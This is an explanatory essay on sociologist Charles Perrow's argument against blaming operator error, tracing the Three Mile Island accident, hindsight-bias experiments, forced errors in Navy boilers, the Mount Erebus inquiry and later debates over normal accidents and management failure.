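# Charles Perrow's critique of blaming operator error after accidents

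## What happened at Three Mile Island, and why did Perrow reject the verdict of operator error?

Charles Perrow (1925–2019) was an American sociologist of organizations who became known outside his discipline for his writing on accidents. An operator is the person who runs a system directly, such as a control-room worker, a pilot or a ship's officer. A finding of operator error attributes an accident to what that person did or failed to do. Perrow thought this finding usually explains little. He accepted that operators make mistakes, but he argued that investigators often identify the mistake only afterwards, with knowledge the operator lacked, and that the finding then protects the people who designed, managed and owned the system from blame.

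Perrow came to the subject through the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. According to *A Career That's No Accident*, a profile of Perrow in IEEE Spectrum, industrial accidents had never interested him until the government commission investigating this one asked for his help. He contributed a background paper, which his CV lists as "TMI--A Normal Accident". Some web pages wrongly list him as a member of the commission. The report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) names twelve members under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, and the sociologist among them was Cora Marrett of the University of Wisconsin. Perrow published his own interpretation of the accident in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), an article in the journal *Society*, and then in a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984).

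A normal accident, also called a system accident, arises from unexpected interactions among several failures in a complex, tightly coupled system. Perrow called such accidents normal because they come with the type of system, not because they are frequent. Better training and equipment make them rarer but cannot rule them out. The complexity is interactive, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. In its summary of *Normal Accidents*, the US health-research agency AHRQ puts the threshold at the point where no single operator can immediately foresee what a given action will do. Tight coupling is a lack of slack between parts or steps, so that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. In the 1981 article, Perrow had not yet separated interactive complexity from tight coupling.

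### The plant and its instruments

Metropolitan Edison, a local utility, ran the TMI-2 reactor, which Babcock & Wilcox had supplied. Pumps pushed water through the core, where uranium fuel heated it, and then through two steam generators, where it heated a second loop of water. The water in the second loop boiled, and its steam drove the turbine. The water in the first loop was supposed to stay liquid, because steam cools fuel less well and a core that loses too much water becomes uncovered and overheats. High pressure, normally 2,155 pounds per square inch, kept the first loop's water from boiling.

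A tank called the pressurizer maintained that pressure. It held water with a cushion of steam on top, and the operators watched its water level closely because no instrument showed directly how much water covered the core. As long as the loop contained only liquid, a normal level in the pressurizer meant the loop was full. The operators' training had also taught them to fear letting water fill the pressurizer and squeeze out the steam. The system would then "go solid", which would make pressure hard to control and might damage equipment. Perrow adds that going solid is also expensive, because the plant takes a long time to restart and the utility has to buy electricity in the meantime.

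### The accident, step by step

The pumps feeding the steam generators stopped 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m., probably because water had leaked into an air line that controlled some valves. The turbine shut down within two seconds. With less heat leaving the first loop, its pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened as designed to let steam out. Eight seconds in, the control rods dropped and stopped the nuclear reaction. Radioactive decay kept producing heat at about 6 percent of the earlier rate, so the core still needed cooling.

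Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and no indicator showed the valve's actual position. The utility had installed this light after the same valve stuck open a year before. For the next two hours and 22 minutes, cooling water drained out through the valve while the crew believed it was shut. In the first 100 minutes, the system lost some 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity.

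Two minutes in, with pressure dropping sharply, the emergency high-pressure injection system came on automatically and began pouring in about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators now had conflicting readings, because the low pressure suggested a leak while the high and rising pressurizer level suggested too much water. (Perrow's article slightly misdescribes this as a conflict between two pressures.) The operators relied on the level. Edward Frederick, one of the two control-room operators on shift, shut down one injection pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later told the President's Commission that he had judged the injection excessive and expected a solid system.

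None of them saw why the level was rising. By the sixth minute the falling pressure had let water in the reactor start to boil, and the steam bubbles were pushing water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge climbed as the core lost water. The control room displayed temperature and pressure separately, but nothing on the panels combined them to show that the coolant was turning to steam. So the crew, still worried about going solid, began to drain off more water.

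The crew had other clues, but most had an innocent explanation. The drain pipe below the relief valve was hot, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But a valve there had leaked for weeks, the pipe always ran hot, and William Zewe, the shift supervisor, attributed the reading to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. He remembered a reading of about 230°F, but the recorded data reached 285°F. More than 100 alarms had sounded in the first minutes, the crew had no way to silence the trivial ones, and the alarm printer fell more than two hours behind. The crew also lost time to two closed valves that kept emergency water from the steam generators for eight minutes, though the Commission thought this lapse had no significant effect on the outcome.

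George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and was as puzzled as the operators, because he had never seen the level so high and the pressure so low at once. Shortly after 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water, and the operators followed their training and turned them off. Somebody finally had a backup valve closed at 6:22, which stopped the leak. By then the top of the core was uncovered, and high-pressure injection did not resume for most of an hour. The Commission estimated that the metal cladding failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods, but it expected the radiation released to have a negligible effect on health.

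### Three verdicts

Perrow reports that Babcock & Wilcox, at a press conference two months later, identified one equipment failure, the relief valve, and said the plant had planned means of coping with it. The company said the accident happened because the operators then failed to follow correct procedures, and that the event would have been trivial if they had been alert.

The physics supports the company. The Commission itself found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck, if the operators had left high-pressure injection running. Perrow too lists the cutback in injection as the most significant error "by all accounts", so the dispute is over how much of the accident it explains.

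The President's Commission thought operator error explained rather little about the accident. It agreed that the operators could have kept the incident minor, but wrote that this "does not speak to the fundamental causes" of the accident. It found that the operators' training was greatly deficient, their written procedures were confusing enough to lead a reader to the steps they took, lessons from earlier incidents had not reached them, and the control room was seriously inadequate for an emergency. The Commission held the utility, the equipment suppliers and the federal regulator responsible for these shortcomings. Yet the preface to the same report states that "the major cause of the accident was due to inappropriate actions" by operators and their supervisors, and its narrative calls the crew "oblivious" to the danger of uncovering the core. Perrow concluded from these passages that the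 Commission had blamed everyone, but the operators most of all. The report supports his reading, but it also supports the view that the fundamental causes lay elsewhere.

The Essex Corporation, a consultancy that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission hired to study the human side of the accident, gave a third verdict. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) concentrated on the first 150 minutes. They built a full-scale mock-up of the control panels from 280 photographs and had the crew from that shift walk through what they had done. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. On the panels for the reactor coolant, the pressurizer and the secondary loop, the displays failed 91 percent of the applicable design criteria. The operators themselves had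 made 800 changes to the labels. Simulators were the best way to learn to diagnose a plant in trouble, but they took up 5 percent of training time. The training program still fully met government standards. The written procedures were grossly inadequate for the two most important decisions that morning, which were whether the relief valve had failed and when to override the injection.

In the Essex study, Malone and colleagues concluded that the errors "were not due to operator deficiencies" and traced them to equipment design, the presentation of information, emergency procedures and training. Perrow treated this as a different conclusion from the Commission's because Malone and colleagues had asked what caused the errors, but he overstated the difference. They said they fully agreed with the Commission and quoted its summing-up at length. They did go further in finding no deficiency in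 the operators, since the Commission had faulted the operators' actions before listing what contributed to them. But the two inquiries agreed on the point that divided Perrow from Babcock & Wilcox. Even Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the Commission who defended the industry in a separate statement, placed the primary responsibility on the utility, with much of it shared by the equipment suppliers and the architect-engineers.

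### What the builder already knew

Perrow's best evidence against the company's verdict is the company's own conduct before the accident. On September 24, 1977, the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back high-pressure injection. The plant was running at only 9 percent power, someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and nothing serious followed. But a crew at a different utility had seen the same readings and responded the same way eighteen months before Three Mile Island, which makes it hard to blame the response on one shift's carelessness.

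Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to investigate, and he came back urging the company to warn its customers. Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling there, pressed the same point. On February 9, 1978, thirteen months before the accident, he wrote a memo, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978), which the Commission's staff later printed. He wrote that if the Toledo event had happened at full power, it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that it would have uncovered the core and damaged fuel. He proposed that operators stop the injection only under two conditions, chiefly that pressure had returned to normal and the water was no hotter than usual. The company would later blame the operators for the accident, but Dunn had put the fault on the company, writing that "we have not supplied sufficient information to reactor operators".

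According to Perrow, the warning then stalled in the customer services division, where staff worried that leaving the injection on would make plants go solid. The division's manager, Karrasch, said he had passed the memo to two subordinates, but neither remembered seeing it. Months later a colleague caught him at the water cooler and asked about it. Karrasch said it was okay, no problem, and hurried off to a meeting, leaving the colleague unsure which problem he meant. The company sent out the instructions after the accident. Perrow puts the delay at nineteen months, which is too high, since Davis-Besse came only eighteen months before TMI-2 failed.

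There were other warnings. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had worked out on paper how a small leak could raise the pressurizer level while pressure fell, and how operators might respond by cutting the injection. Babcock & Wilcox received his analysis in April 1978, took nine months to reply, and never told its customers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the analysis too, and one of its own officials raised the same danger in January 1978, but no notice went out to utilities. The President's Commission counted nine earlier times that relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants.

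These facts weaken the claim that the crew departed from a known correct procedure. The company's training department had assured Dunn and Kelly that operators were taught never to cut back injection during a loss of coolant. But some of the company's own experts feared going solid just as the operators did, and the memo sat for months partly because they could not settle the matter. Perrow writes that on this point the operators did what at least some of the experts had said they should do. The company also changed the plant's design after the accident, which suggests that the crew was not the only problem. The reactor would now shut down whenever the turbine did, which made the relief valve less critical.

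The Commission concluded that timely attention to the warnings would probably have prevented the accident, and that an accident of this kind was eventually inevitable *given* the deficiencies it had listed. Perrow, however, held that it was bound to happen eventually at some plant, no matter how good the plant was. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on his work, quotes the blunt version from his book: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". His larger claim of inevitability is more doubtful. Much of what Malone and colleagues found was ordinary bad design, and two plants of the same period whose designers had started from the operator's needs worked better. The Commission thought that a few fairly cheap changes to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage. An indicator showing the relief valve's true position might have been enough.

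Perrow replies that no instruction can help operators who do not know which accident they are in. He reports that the new rule on injection proved dangerous when another plant followed it some months later, and that it was then revised back toward the old one. If so, what Babcock & Wilcox called the correct procedure was not reliably correct even after everyone had studied the accident. He names neither the plant nor a source, so the example is weak evidence. Better support comes from the Commission's hearings, where one commissioner observed that operators must decide whether to cut back the injection before they can know that cutting it back is wrong, and the Babcock & Wilcox engineer who was testifying agreed.

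## When does an operator's action become an error?

Operators often have to act before they can know what kind of accident they are in, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when it cut back the injection. Once investigators know how the accident ended, they can sort the crew's choices into right and wrong. Perrow called the wrong ones "retrospective errors", because "the judgment becomes an error only after the fact", and he thought most operator errors in normal accidents were of this kind. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a page of excerpts from his book, quotes page 9, where he writes that when failures interact in mysterious ways, saying that the operator "should have zigged instead of zagged is possible only after the fact".

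During the accident, for example, a sudden spike in pressure set off a safeguard system. An operator later testified that the crew "kind of wrote it off" as a possible instrument malfunction. Perrow found this reasonable because other instruments were malfunctioning. But he also mentions a Senate investigation that found at least one person had drawn the correct conclusion at the time. This finding makes it hard to accept, as a general rule, the book's stronger claim that before the accident "no one could know what was going on".

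Perrow presumed that operators often depart from written procedures without causing trouble. Nobody investigates those cases, so nobody credits the operator or corrects the manual, even if the departure worked better than the rule. When an accident follows, investigators blame the operator for the departure and usually don't review the procedure. Perrow wrote that "the cards are stacked" in favor of finding operator error. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* extends the argument to whole plants. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them, but no one studies the plants that had both and ran safely. The accident may have needed a third condition, C, which then goes unnoticed and unrepaired.

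### Counting the departures that went well

Suppose operators at a group of plants depart from procedure 1,000 times. In 990 cases the departure is harmless or helpful, and in 10 an accident follows. Investigators who study only the accidents will find a departure in every one, so breaking the rules will look like the cause. But only 1 percent of the departures were followed by an accident, and the investigators can't learn that from the accidents alone.

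The 1 percent accident rate does not show that departures are safe, either. It would be a terrible risk if the accident were a damaged reactor. To judge whether the departures were dangerous, the inquiry would need the accident rate when operators followed the procedure, which the ten accident files cannot show. If operators followed it 99,000 times without an accident, departing from it would look very dangerous. But if almost everyone ignored the procedure and operators followed it only 20 times, the absence of accidents would be very little evidence that following it was safer. Even if following it carried a 5 percent risk, five times the risk of departing from it, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of no accidents in 20 uses.

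The situations would also have to be comparable. Operators probably improvise more when a plant is already in trouble, which would make departures look worse than they are.

Perrow's argument weakens conclusions drawn from accident files alone, but he had no counts of this kind, so it does not show that operators' departures from procedure are usually wise. There is some evidence that errors, at least, greatly outnumber accidents. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on human error, quotes a 1947 study of military aviation by Fitts and Jones in which practically all the pilots, whatever their experience or skill, reported that they sometimes made errors with the cockpit controls. The safety researchers David Woods and Richard Cook write in *Perspectives on Human Error* that such errors often did no harm because the pilots caught them in time.

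### The figure of 60 to 80 percent

The statistic that operator error causes 60 to 80 percent of accidents, which many people credit to Perrow, also comes from looking only at accidents. In *Normal Accidents*, around page 9, Perrow appears to have been describing how many accidents people *attribute* to operators. A slide published by USENIX, a computing association, summarizes the book this way, giving the figure after the words "Tendency to blame operators afterwards". Perrow is also unlikely to have offered the figure as a measure of real errors on the same page where he argued that people can identify such errors only in hindsight.

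The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, changed the figure's meaning in its 1999 report on medical errors. The chapter *Why Do Errors Happen?*, published by National Academies Press, says "Perrow has estimated" that on average 60 to 80 percent of accidents "involve human error". Perrow's figure described how people assign blame, but the chapter presents it as an estimate of how often people fail. The chapter does say that attributing an accident to human error "is not the same as assigning blame", and it warns that hindsight makes it easy to fault an individual and hard to work out what really went wrong. Still, anyone who repeats only the chapter's number attributes to Perrow a claim he was criticizing.

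Read and colleagues report that people across safety-critical industries attribute between 50 and 90 percent of accidents to human failure. The US road-safety agency assigned 94 percent of crashes to the driver, and others turned this into the claim that human error causes 94 percent of serious accidents. Read and colleagues say people use such figures to justify replacing humans with automation, or introducing stricter rules and punishing those who break them. Even an accurate percentage would not be enough to justify either response, because it leaves out the accidents that people prevent and doesn't show how many accidents an automated replacement would have.

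### Warnings picked out afterwards

Perrow made a similar argument about warnings. After an accident, investigators usually find an odd reading, an alarm or an earlier incident elsewhere that should have alerted someone. But such signals are far more common than accidents, and most lead to nothing. Utilities were sending the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and the commission had no reasonable system for analyzing them. After Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox compiled a log of the accident accurate to a tenth of a second, picking out the readings that had mattered from the noise the crew had faced. Perrow concluded that investigators search the wreckage until they find "what can pass for an unheeded warning", and that the warnings of a normal accident are "socially constructed".

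Perrow's encyclopedia entry describes a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe shortly before it released toxic gas. The inspectors returned afterwards, found that the plant had been an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company. Perrow took this as a case of retrospective judgment, but it could equally mean that the first inspection was poor.

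Perrow's argument works better for the control room alarms than for the memos at Babcock & Wilcox. Bert Dunn had described the dangerous action and proposed a remedy thirteen months before the accident, so his warning did not depend on hindsight. Karrasch, the manager who had the memo, insisted that the matter had simply been a low priority compared with the regulator's new safety standards. Perrow agreed, writing that "only in retrospect" had staff assigned the wrong priority. But by his own account, one engineer kept calling for an answer for months, so at least one person thought the priority was wrong at the time. Perrow's DC-10 example has the same weakness, because the airliner's cargo doors blew open three times despite repeated warnings, the third time killing everyone on board.

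### Experiments on hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in three experiments with students in Israel, published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

In the first experiment, students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups. Fischhoff used four events in six versions of the experiment, which gave him 24 comparisons. In all 24, students told that an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability than students told no outcome, by an average of 10.8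 percentage points. In one version, students told no outcome gave the British a 33.8 percent chance of victory, and those told that the British had won gave them 57.2 percent.

The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the account had mattered. One fact was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one version, students who believed the British had won rated it 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those given no ending. Perrow's claim about warnings describes much the same effect, in which a detail looks important once people know an outcome it could explain.

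Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know the ending. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know it. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who had not learned the ending, had answered. Knowing the ending raised these guesses by 8.7 points. This task is the closest to that of an investigator, who also has to work out what someone else could have foreseen. Fischhoff accepted that people can sometimes learn something from an outcome about how likely it was. But he thought it unfair to harshly criticize people who err in fallible systems without admitting that the systems are fallible and trying to improve them.

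Later attempts to repeat his work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a clear average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment in a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. Their pooled comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. So it is unclear how strong the bias is, at least for short accounts of unfamiliar events. Perrow's point about unrecorded departures does not depend on the bias, because even an unbiased investigator cannot count cases that nobody wrote down.

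Outcome bias, the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result, bears more directly on blame. Woods and Cook describe a 1991 study in which anesthesiologists tended to rate the same care as substandard when the patient had a bad outcome and acceptable when the outcome was neutral.

### What did the operator know at the time?

Woods and Cook instead reconstruct the situation as the operator saw it. By *local rationality*, they mean that people act sensibly given what they know, what they are attending to and which goals they are trying to balance. The idea builds on the economist Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, which starts from the fact that nobody can consider all the relevant information. An action can be rational in this sense and still be mistaken or break a written rule. The crew at Three Mile Island knew what its training had taught, was watching the pressurizer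 level and wanted to avoid going solid, so cutting back the injection made sense to them. The operators also misread the drain-pipe temperature as lower than it was, and Perrow thought this was probably because a higher figure did not fit what they believed was happening.

Woods and Cook treat some locally rational actions as open to criticism. They write that the crew at Three Mile Island seems to have shown *fixation*, in which people start with an assessment that fits the early evidence and then keep it despite chances to revise it. This criticism does not assume that the crew could foresee the outcome. It does require showing that the contrary evidence was noticeable at the time, and people easily overestimate how noticeable it was in hindsight.

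Investigators can also make almost any action look sensible by assuming the right beliefs behind it. A better test is to compare operators who face the same problem. This comparison favors the Three Mile Island operators, because the crew at Davis-Besse had already made the same choice. It can also count against a crew. Woods and Cook describe a study of simulated flights in which the better crews kept track of how several problems affected one another, while weaker crews solved one problem but made another worse.

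### The two closed valves

Some errors can be recognized without knowing the outcome. The psychologist James Reason, whose definitions the Institute of Medicine adopted, separated *lapses*, in which someone forgets to do what they intended, from *mistakes*, in which someone carries out a wrong plan. If cutting back the injection was an error, it was a mistake, and recognizing it required a diagnosis that the crew did not have. By contrast, someone had closed two valves for a routine test and nobody had reopened them, which blocked emergency water to the steam generators. Anyone who had checked the valves before the accident could have said that this was wrong.

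Perrow called leaving valves in the wrong position the most blatant operator error at Three Mile Island, but he argued that such slips are bound to happen. Staff testified that a plant with one or two thousand valves could expect to have one or two out of position at times, and that checking every valve on every shift was unrealistic. One operator knew of two cases in the previous year and about five in the unit's short history. The plant locked its most important valves and kept a record of them, but the record was not always up to date. Perrow doubted that more education or training would prevent these slips, just as it doesn't stop people from locking themselves out of their cars.

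This answer treats the closed valves as an error before anything went wrong, so the idea of retrospective error does not cover them. The remaining argument is about who should have planned for the slip. If valves end up in the wrong position at a fairly steady rate, punishing one worker will not change the rate, and the plant's managers and designers should expect such slips. But people can also guard against a slip they can predict. Few of the plant's valves could cut off emergency cooling water, and those few could have had a second check after every test, even if double-checking every valve in the plant was impractical. They needed that check more than most valves, because a closed valve on an emergency line causes no trouble until there is an emergency. The President's Commission found that the lapse mattered little in this case. The cutback in injection did far more damage, and it was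 much harder to recognize as an error at the time.

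## Why does blame settle on operators, and what does it hide?

Punishing one worker for leaving a valve closed does little to prevent the next slip, but organizations often do it. Perrow (1982) tried to explain why in *The Organizational Context of Human Factors*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, and published a version the next year in the journal *Administrative Science Quarterly*.

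Perrow argued that operator error is either a residual category or a political one. Investigators use it as a residual category when they find no broken equipment and conclude that the operator must have been at fault. Managers use it politically when they presume that the design is sound. They want sophisticated designs and believe these fail less often than simple ones, so they attribute any failure to the operators.

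Equipment can work exactly as designed and still mislead people, as the valve light at Three Mile Island did, so finding that it worked does not show that the operators were at fault. If managers presume the design is sound and therefore attribute every accident to operators, no accident can count as evidence against the design.

Perrow found it odd that operator error was such a popular verdict, because people are harder to change than machines, so blaming them ought to be discouraging. But he thought it spared everyone a worse conclusion, that nobody should build a dangerous system that engineers can't make safe. He wrote that his account of the verdict could be "convincingly demonstrated", but he counted no investigations, and he described most of his analysis of how organizations shape design as conjecture. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), engineers who otherwise criticize his theory,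 offer some support in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They write that landing on an aircraft carrier is the hardest task a naval aviator faces, and that the many resulting accidents "are usually blamed on the pilot".

### Forced errors

Perrow used the term "forced errors" for mistakes that the design of the equipment or task induces. He borrowed it from tennis, where a forced error is a miss that the opponent's good shot made likely. On one moon flight, ground controllers gave dangerously wrong readings three times because three clocks with identical features stood close together. On the DC-10, a worker could force the cargo door shut so that it looked safely closed, but it would then blow open as the cabin pressurized.

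Perrow's largest example was a steam propulsion system that the US Navy installed in about 100 ships. It doubled the steam pressure, from about 600 to 1,200 pounds per square inch. In five years the ships had 37 serious boiler explosions, which killed nobody but seriously injured a few sailors. The system extended through four decks and had hundreds of gauges and even more valves. Six people ran it using 67 sets of procedures. Some valves had the wrong labels, and the diagrams did not match the equipment. To reach some valves and gauges, sailors needed a ladder and a flashlight or had to lift a heavy deck plate.

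Lighting the boiler was the most critical step, and it required people on different decks to coordinate by loudspeaker while wearing ear protection. The noise was so bad that one crew member served as a messenger. On one carrier the entire boiler crew turned over within 15 months, and new sailors learned mostly by following someone around.

It would be unfair to treat a sailor who opened a mislabelled valve as simply careless. But Perrow does not report how many of the 37 explosions began with a sailor's mistake, or how often the older, lower-pressure boilers exploded. His evidence shows that the system made errors more likely, but not how much damage those errors did. The case is still a good example of what a finding of operator error can hide, because a replacement sailor would have had the same labels and gauges.

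### Who pays for a bad design?

Perrow explained such designs by who bore the consequences, not by engineers' ignorance. In most high-technology systems, the operators bore them. The engineer probably never heard about the trouble, and top managers heard little about it, perhaps after they had awarded the next contract. When operators complained, everyone else judged the complaint self-serving.

Engineers also had reasons to prefer designs that were hard to operate. Their training and companies rewarded compact layouts, new equipment and low construction costs. Operators needed controls they could reach and tell apart, proven equipment and easy maintenance. Human factors engineers, who specialize in fitting machines to people, were supposed to represent these needs, but they were few and had little power. The Navy had eight of them available to influence its next fleet, a program worth several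 billion dollars.

An example from Boeing shows how much proof human factors engineers needed to persuade designers. A radio receiver for the new 767 had knobs that were very hard to turn. The designers dismissed a human factors engineer's warning about this, as well as a test showing that many people could not turn the knobs at all. They accepted the problem only after the engineer measured the force needed to turn knobs on three older Boeing aircraft and formally presented the numbers. By then Boeing had ordered the equipment, and people there estimated that the problem cost about half a million dollars. Perrow considered Boeing's use of human factors specialists exemplary, so those in the Navy probably had a harder time.

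Perrow held top management largely responsible for badly designed equipment, because it could reward engineers for usable designs or require a human factors engineer to approve them. Many executives had little reason to do either. Naval procurement officers, for example, changed jobs every two or three years, while equipment took years to arrive. Airline executives gave design more attention. Perrow thought this was because customers could choose another aircraft and because crashes led to independent investigations and lawsuits. If he was right, operators get better equipment when bad equipment has consequences for powerful people.

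### Which kind of accident would an owner prefer?

How an owner explains an accident also affects what the owner may have to pay. In his 1981 article, Perrow ranked the labels that owners and managers prefer. Their favorite is *unique*, as when a giant earthquake collapses a building, because nobody could reasonably have guarded against the accident and so nobody is liable. He doubted that the label was always honest. A bomber once crashed two miles short of a nuclear plant in Michigan. Hitting the plant might have looked like a freak event, even though pilots from the nearby base routinely flew close to it despite regular warnings not to.

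If an owner can't call the accident unique, the next best label is *discrete*, meaning that one thing went wrong, such as a part, a limited piece of the design or an operator's action, and the owner can fix it. The owner may be liable, but only to a limited extent, since everyone accepts that things sometimes fail. More important to Perrow, nobody will demand that the owner abandon the system. Babcock & Wilcox gave this kind of account of Three Mile Island, blaming one faulty valve and a crew that mishandled it. Blaming the crew is also safer for a manufacturer than blaming the design, which all its other plants share. When the company did change the design after the accident, one of its officials was reluctant to testify that this meant the original had a problem.

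Owners try to avoid the label *calculated risk*, which means that they knew of the danger and accepted it. In 1973, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission decided that existing plants, and those it would license over the next four years, did not need a backup emergency shutdown system, because adding one would cost too much. It would be hard to blame bad luck for an accident that such a system would have prevented. Perrow admitted that this category was messy, since in some sense people calculate every risk they know about. Owners are even less willing to use his own category, the normal accident, because they would be admitting both liability and the prospect of more disasters.

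Liability is probably not the only motive for blaming operators, at least in nuclear power. Perrow noted that federal law limited what a utility would owe after an accident and that the utility could pass costs on to its customers. Fear that the public would turn against the technology may have mattered more.

### Mount Erebus and the pilots who could fight back

Operators do not always have to accept the blame. On November 28, 1979, an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight over Antarctica flew into Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. New Zealand's chief inspector of air accidents, Ron Chippindale, gave the probable cause as the captain's decision to continue at low level toward an area of poor visibility when the crew was unsure of its position.

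In 1981, however, a royal commission under the judge Peter Mahon cleared the crew and blamed the airline, whose witnesses he accused of "an orchestrated litany of lies". Airline staff had changed the coordinates in the flight computer hours before departure and had not told the crew. The pilots believed they were flying down the flat expanse of McMurdo Sound, but the computer was taking them toward the mountain. They were in clear air beneath cloud, in light that made a rising white slope look like level ground.

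The courts rejected Mahon's accusation of organized deceit. New Zealand's Court of Appeal quashed his order that the airline pay costs, and in 1983 the Privy Council in London, then the country's highest court, upheld that decision. The Privy Council found that Mahon had no evidence of a conspiracy and had not given the people he accused a fair chance to answer. Neither court overturned his finding on the cause of the crash.

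Perrow cited Mahon's report as a striking reversal of a finding against pilots. He thought airline pilots could resist such findings because they had status and a strong union, and the American pilots' association could afford to investigate every accident that officials labelled pilot error. Workers at nuclear and chemical plants and enlisted sailors had lower pay and status, so they were less able to contest the label. The reversal in the Erebus case also depended on a government willing to appoint a commission and a judge willing to pursue the change of coordinates. But if Perrow was even partly right, a low rate of operator-error findings in an industry may only reflect its operators' ability to contest them.

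### Does the critique only move the blame upward?

Perrow's argument could also excuse the people he preferred to blame, because designers and managers don't know how things will end either. He applied it consistently in 1981, when he excused the Babcock & Wilcox staff who let the warning memo stall as wrong only in retrospect. The 1982 report excuses design engineers because they respond to the rewards their superiors set, but it doesn't excuse top managers, who also respond to rewards. Perrow even repeats a story in which the Air Force's chief of staff could not stop his own bureaucracy from complicating a cheap fighter plane. The best defense of blaming top managers is that they usually have the most power to change the equipment and the incentives. That is a good reason to direct reforms at them, but it doesn't show that they behaved worse than anyone else.

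Perrow does accuse executives of behaving badly in his later work. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), he separated the ordinary failures of organizations from "executive failure", in which a chief executive ignores warnings from the staff and forces them into unsafe practices. He said the nuclear industry offered very good evidence of it. He also argued that people use organizations for ends other than the official ones, and that only effective regulation could prevent this. The subtitle of his concluding chapter, *The Enduring Sources of Failure*, lists organizational, executive and regulatory failure. According to *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019), an essay on his criticism of regulators, he faulted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for giving in to the industry, having politically beholden commissioners and employing too few inspectors.

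In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Perrow wrote that businesses often have economic incentives "not to try very hard to play it safe". He still expected operator errors, but listed them alongside failures of design, components and procedures. The article's abstract mentions failed regulation and ignored warnings, but also presents Fukushima as the kind of cascading disaster that normal accidents produce.

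A year later he had changed his mind. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, wrote that neither Fukushima nor the 1986 Chernobyl disaster was a normal accident, because in a normal accident everyone tries very hard to play safe. Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, had by then admitted that it chose to ignore warnings of earthquakes and tsunamis, evaded regulations and trained its workers poorly. Perrow concluded that management failures had caused the disaster and that complexity and tight coupling had only contributed to it. He said the same of the Bhopal, Exxon Valdez and Gulf of Mexico disasters.

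Some of these charges do not depend on hindsight, since anyone could have recognized the evaded rules and poor training before the tsunami. The ignored tsunami warnings are harder to judge, given Perrow's own argument about warnings picked out after an accident. The company's admission that it deliberately ignored them supports his case, but it also came after the disaster.

His original example, the Three Mile Island accident, also fits the 2012 definition poorly. Before the accident, the utility had run the plant for weeks with a leaking relief valve, and the manufacturer had failed to pass on a specific warning, so it is hard to say that everyone there was trying very hard to play safe. In 1981 Perrow had argued that such conditions were fairly normal in complex industrial systems and that the utility was not particularly derelict. If so, very few accidents would meet his later definition,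 and most would count as management failures.

### Was a safer design available?

Perrow's claim that some accidents are inevitable could excuse executives as easily as operators. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects that claim. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), she, Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling raise the risk of accidents. But they argue that the risk depends on each system's design, and that engineers can usually control how complex and tightly coupled a system is. Commercial aircraft, which Perrow listed among the systems most prone to normal accidents, have a very low accident rate.

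They trace his pessimism to redundancy, the practice of adding backups. Perrow showed that backups make a system more complicated and can themselves cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. But engineers can also replace a hazardous material, separate parts that need not interact, or make some errors nearly impossible, for example by using connectors that fit together only the right way. Dulac and colleagues write that the most cost-effective methods often reduce complexity.

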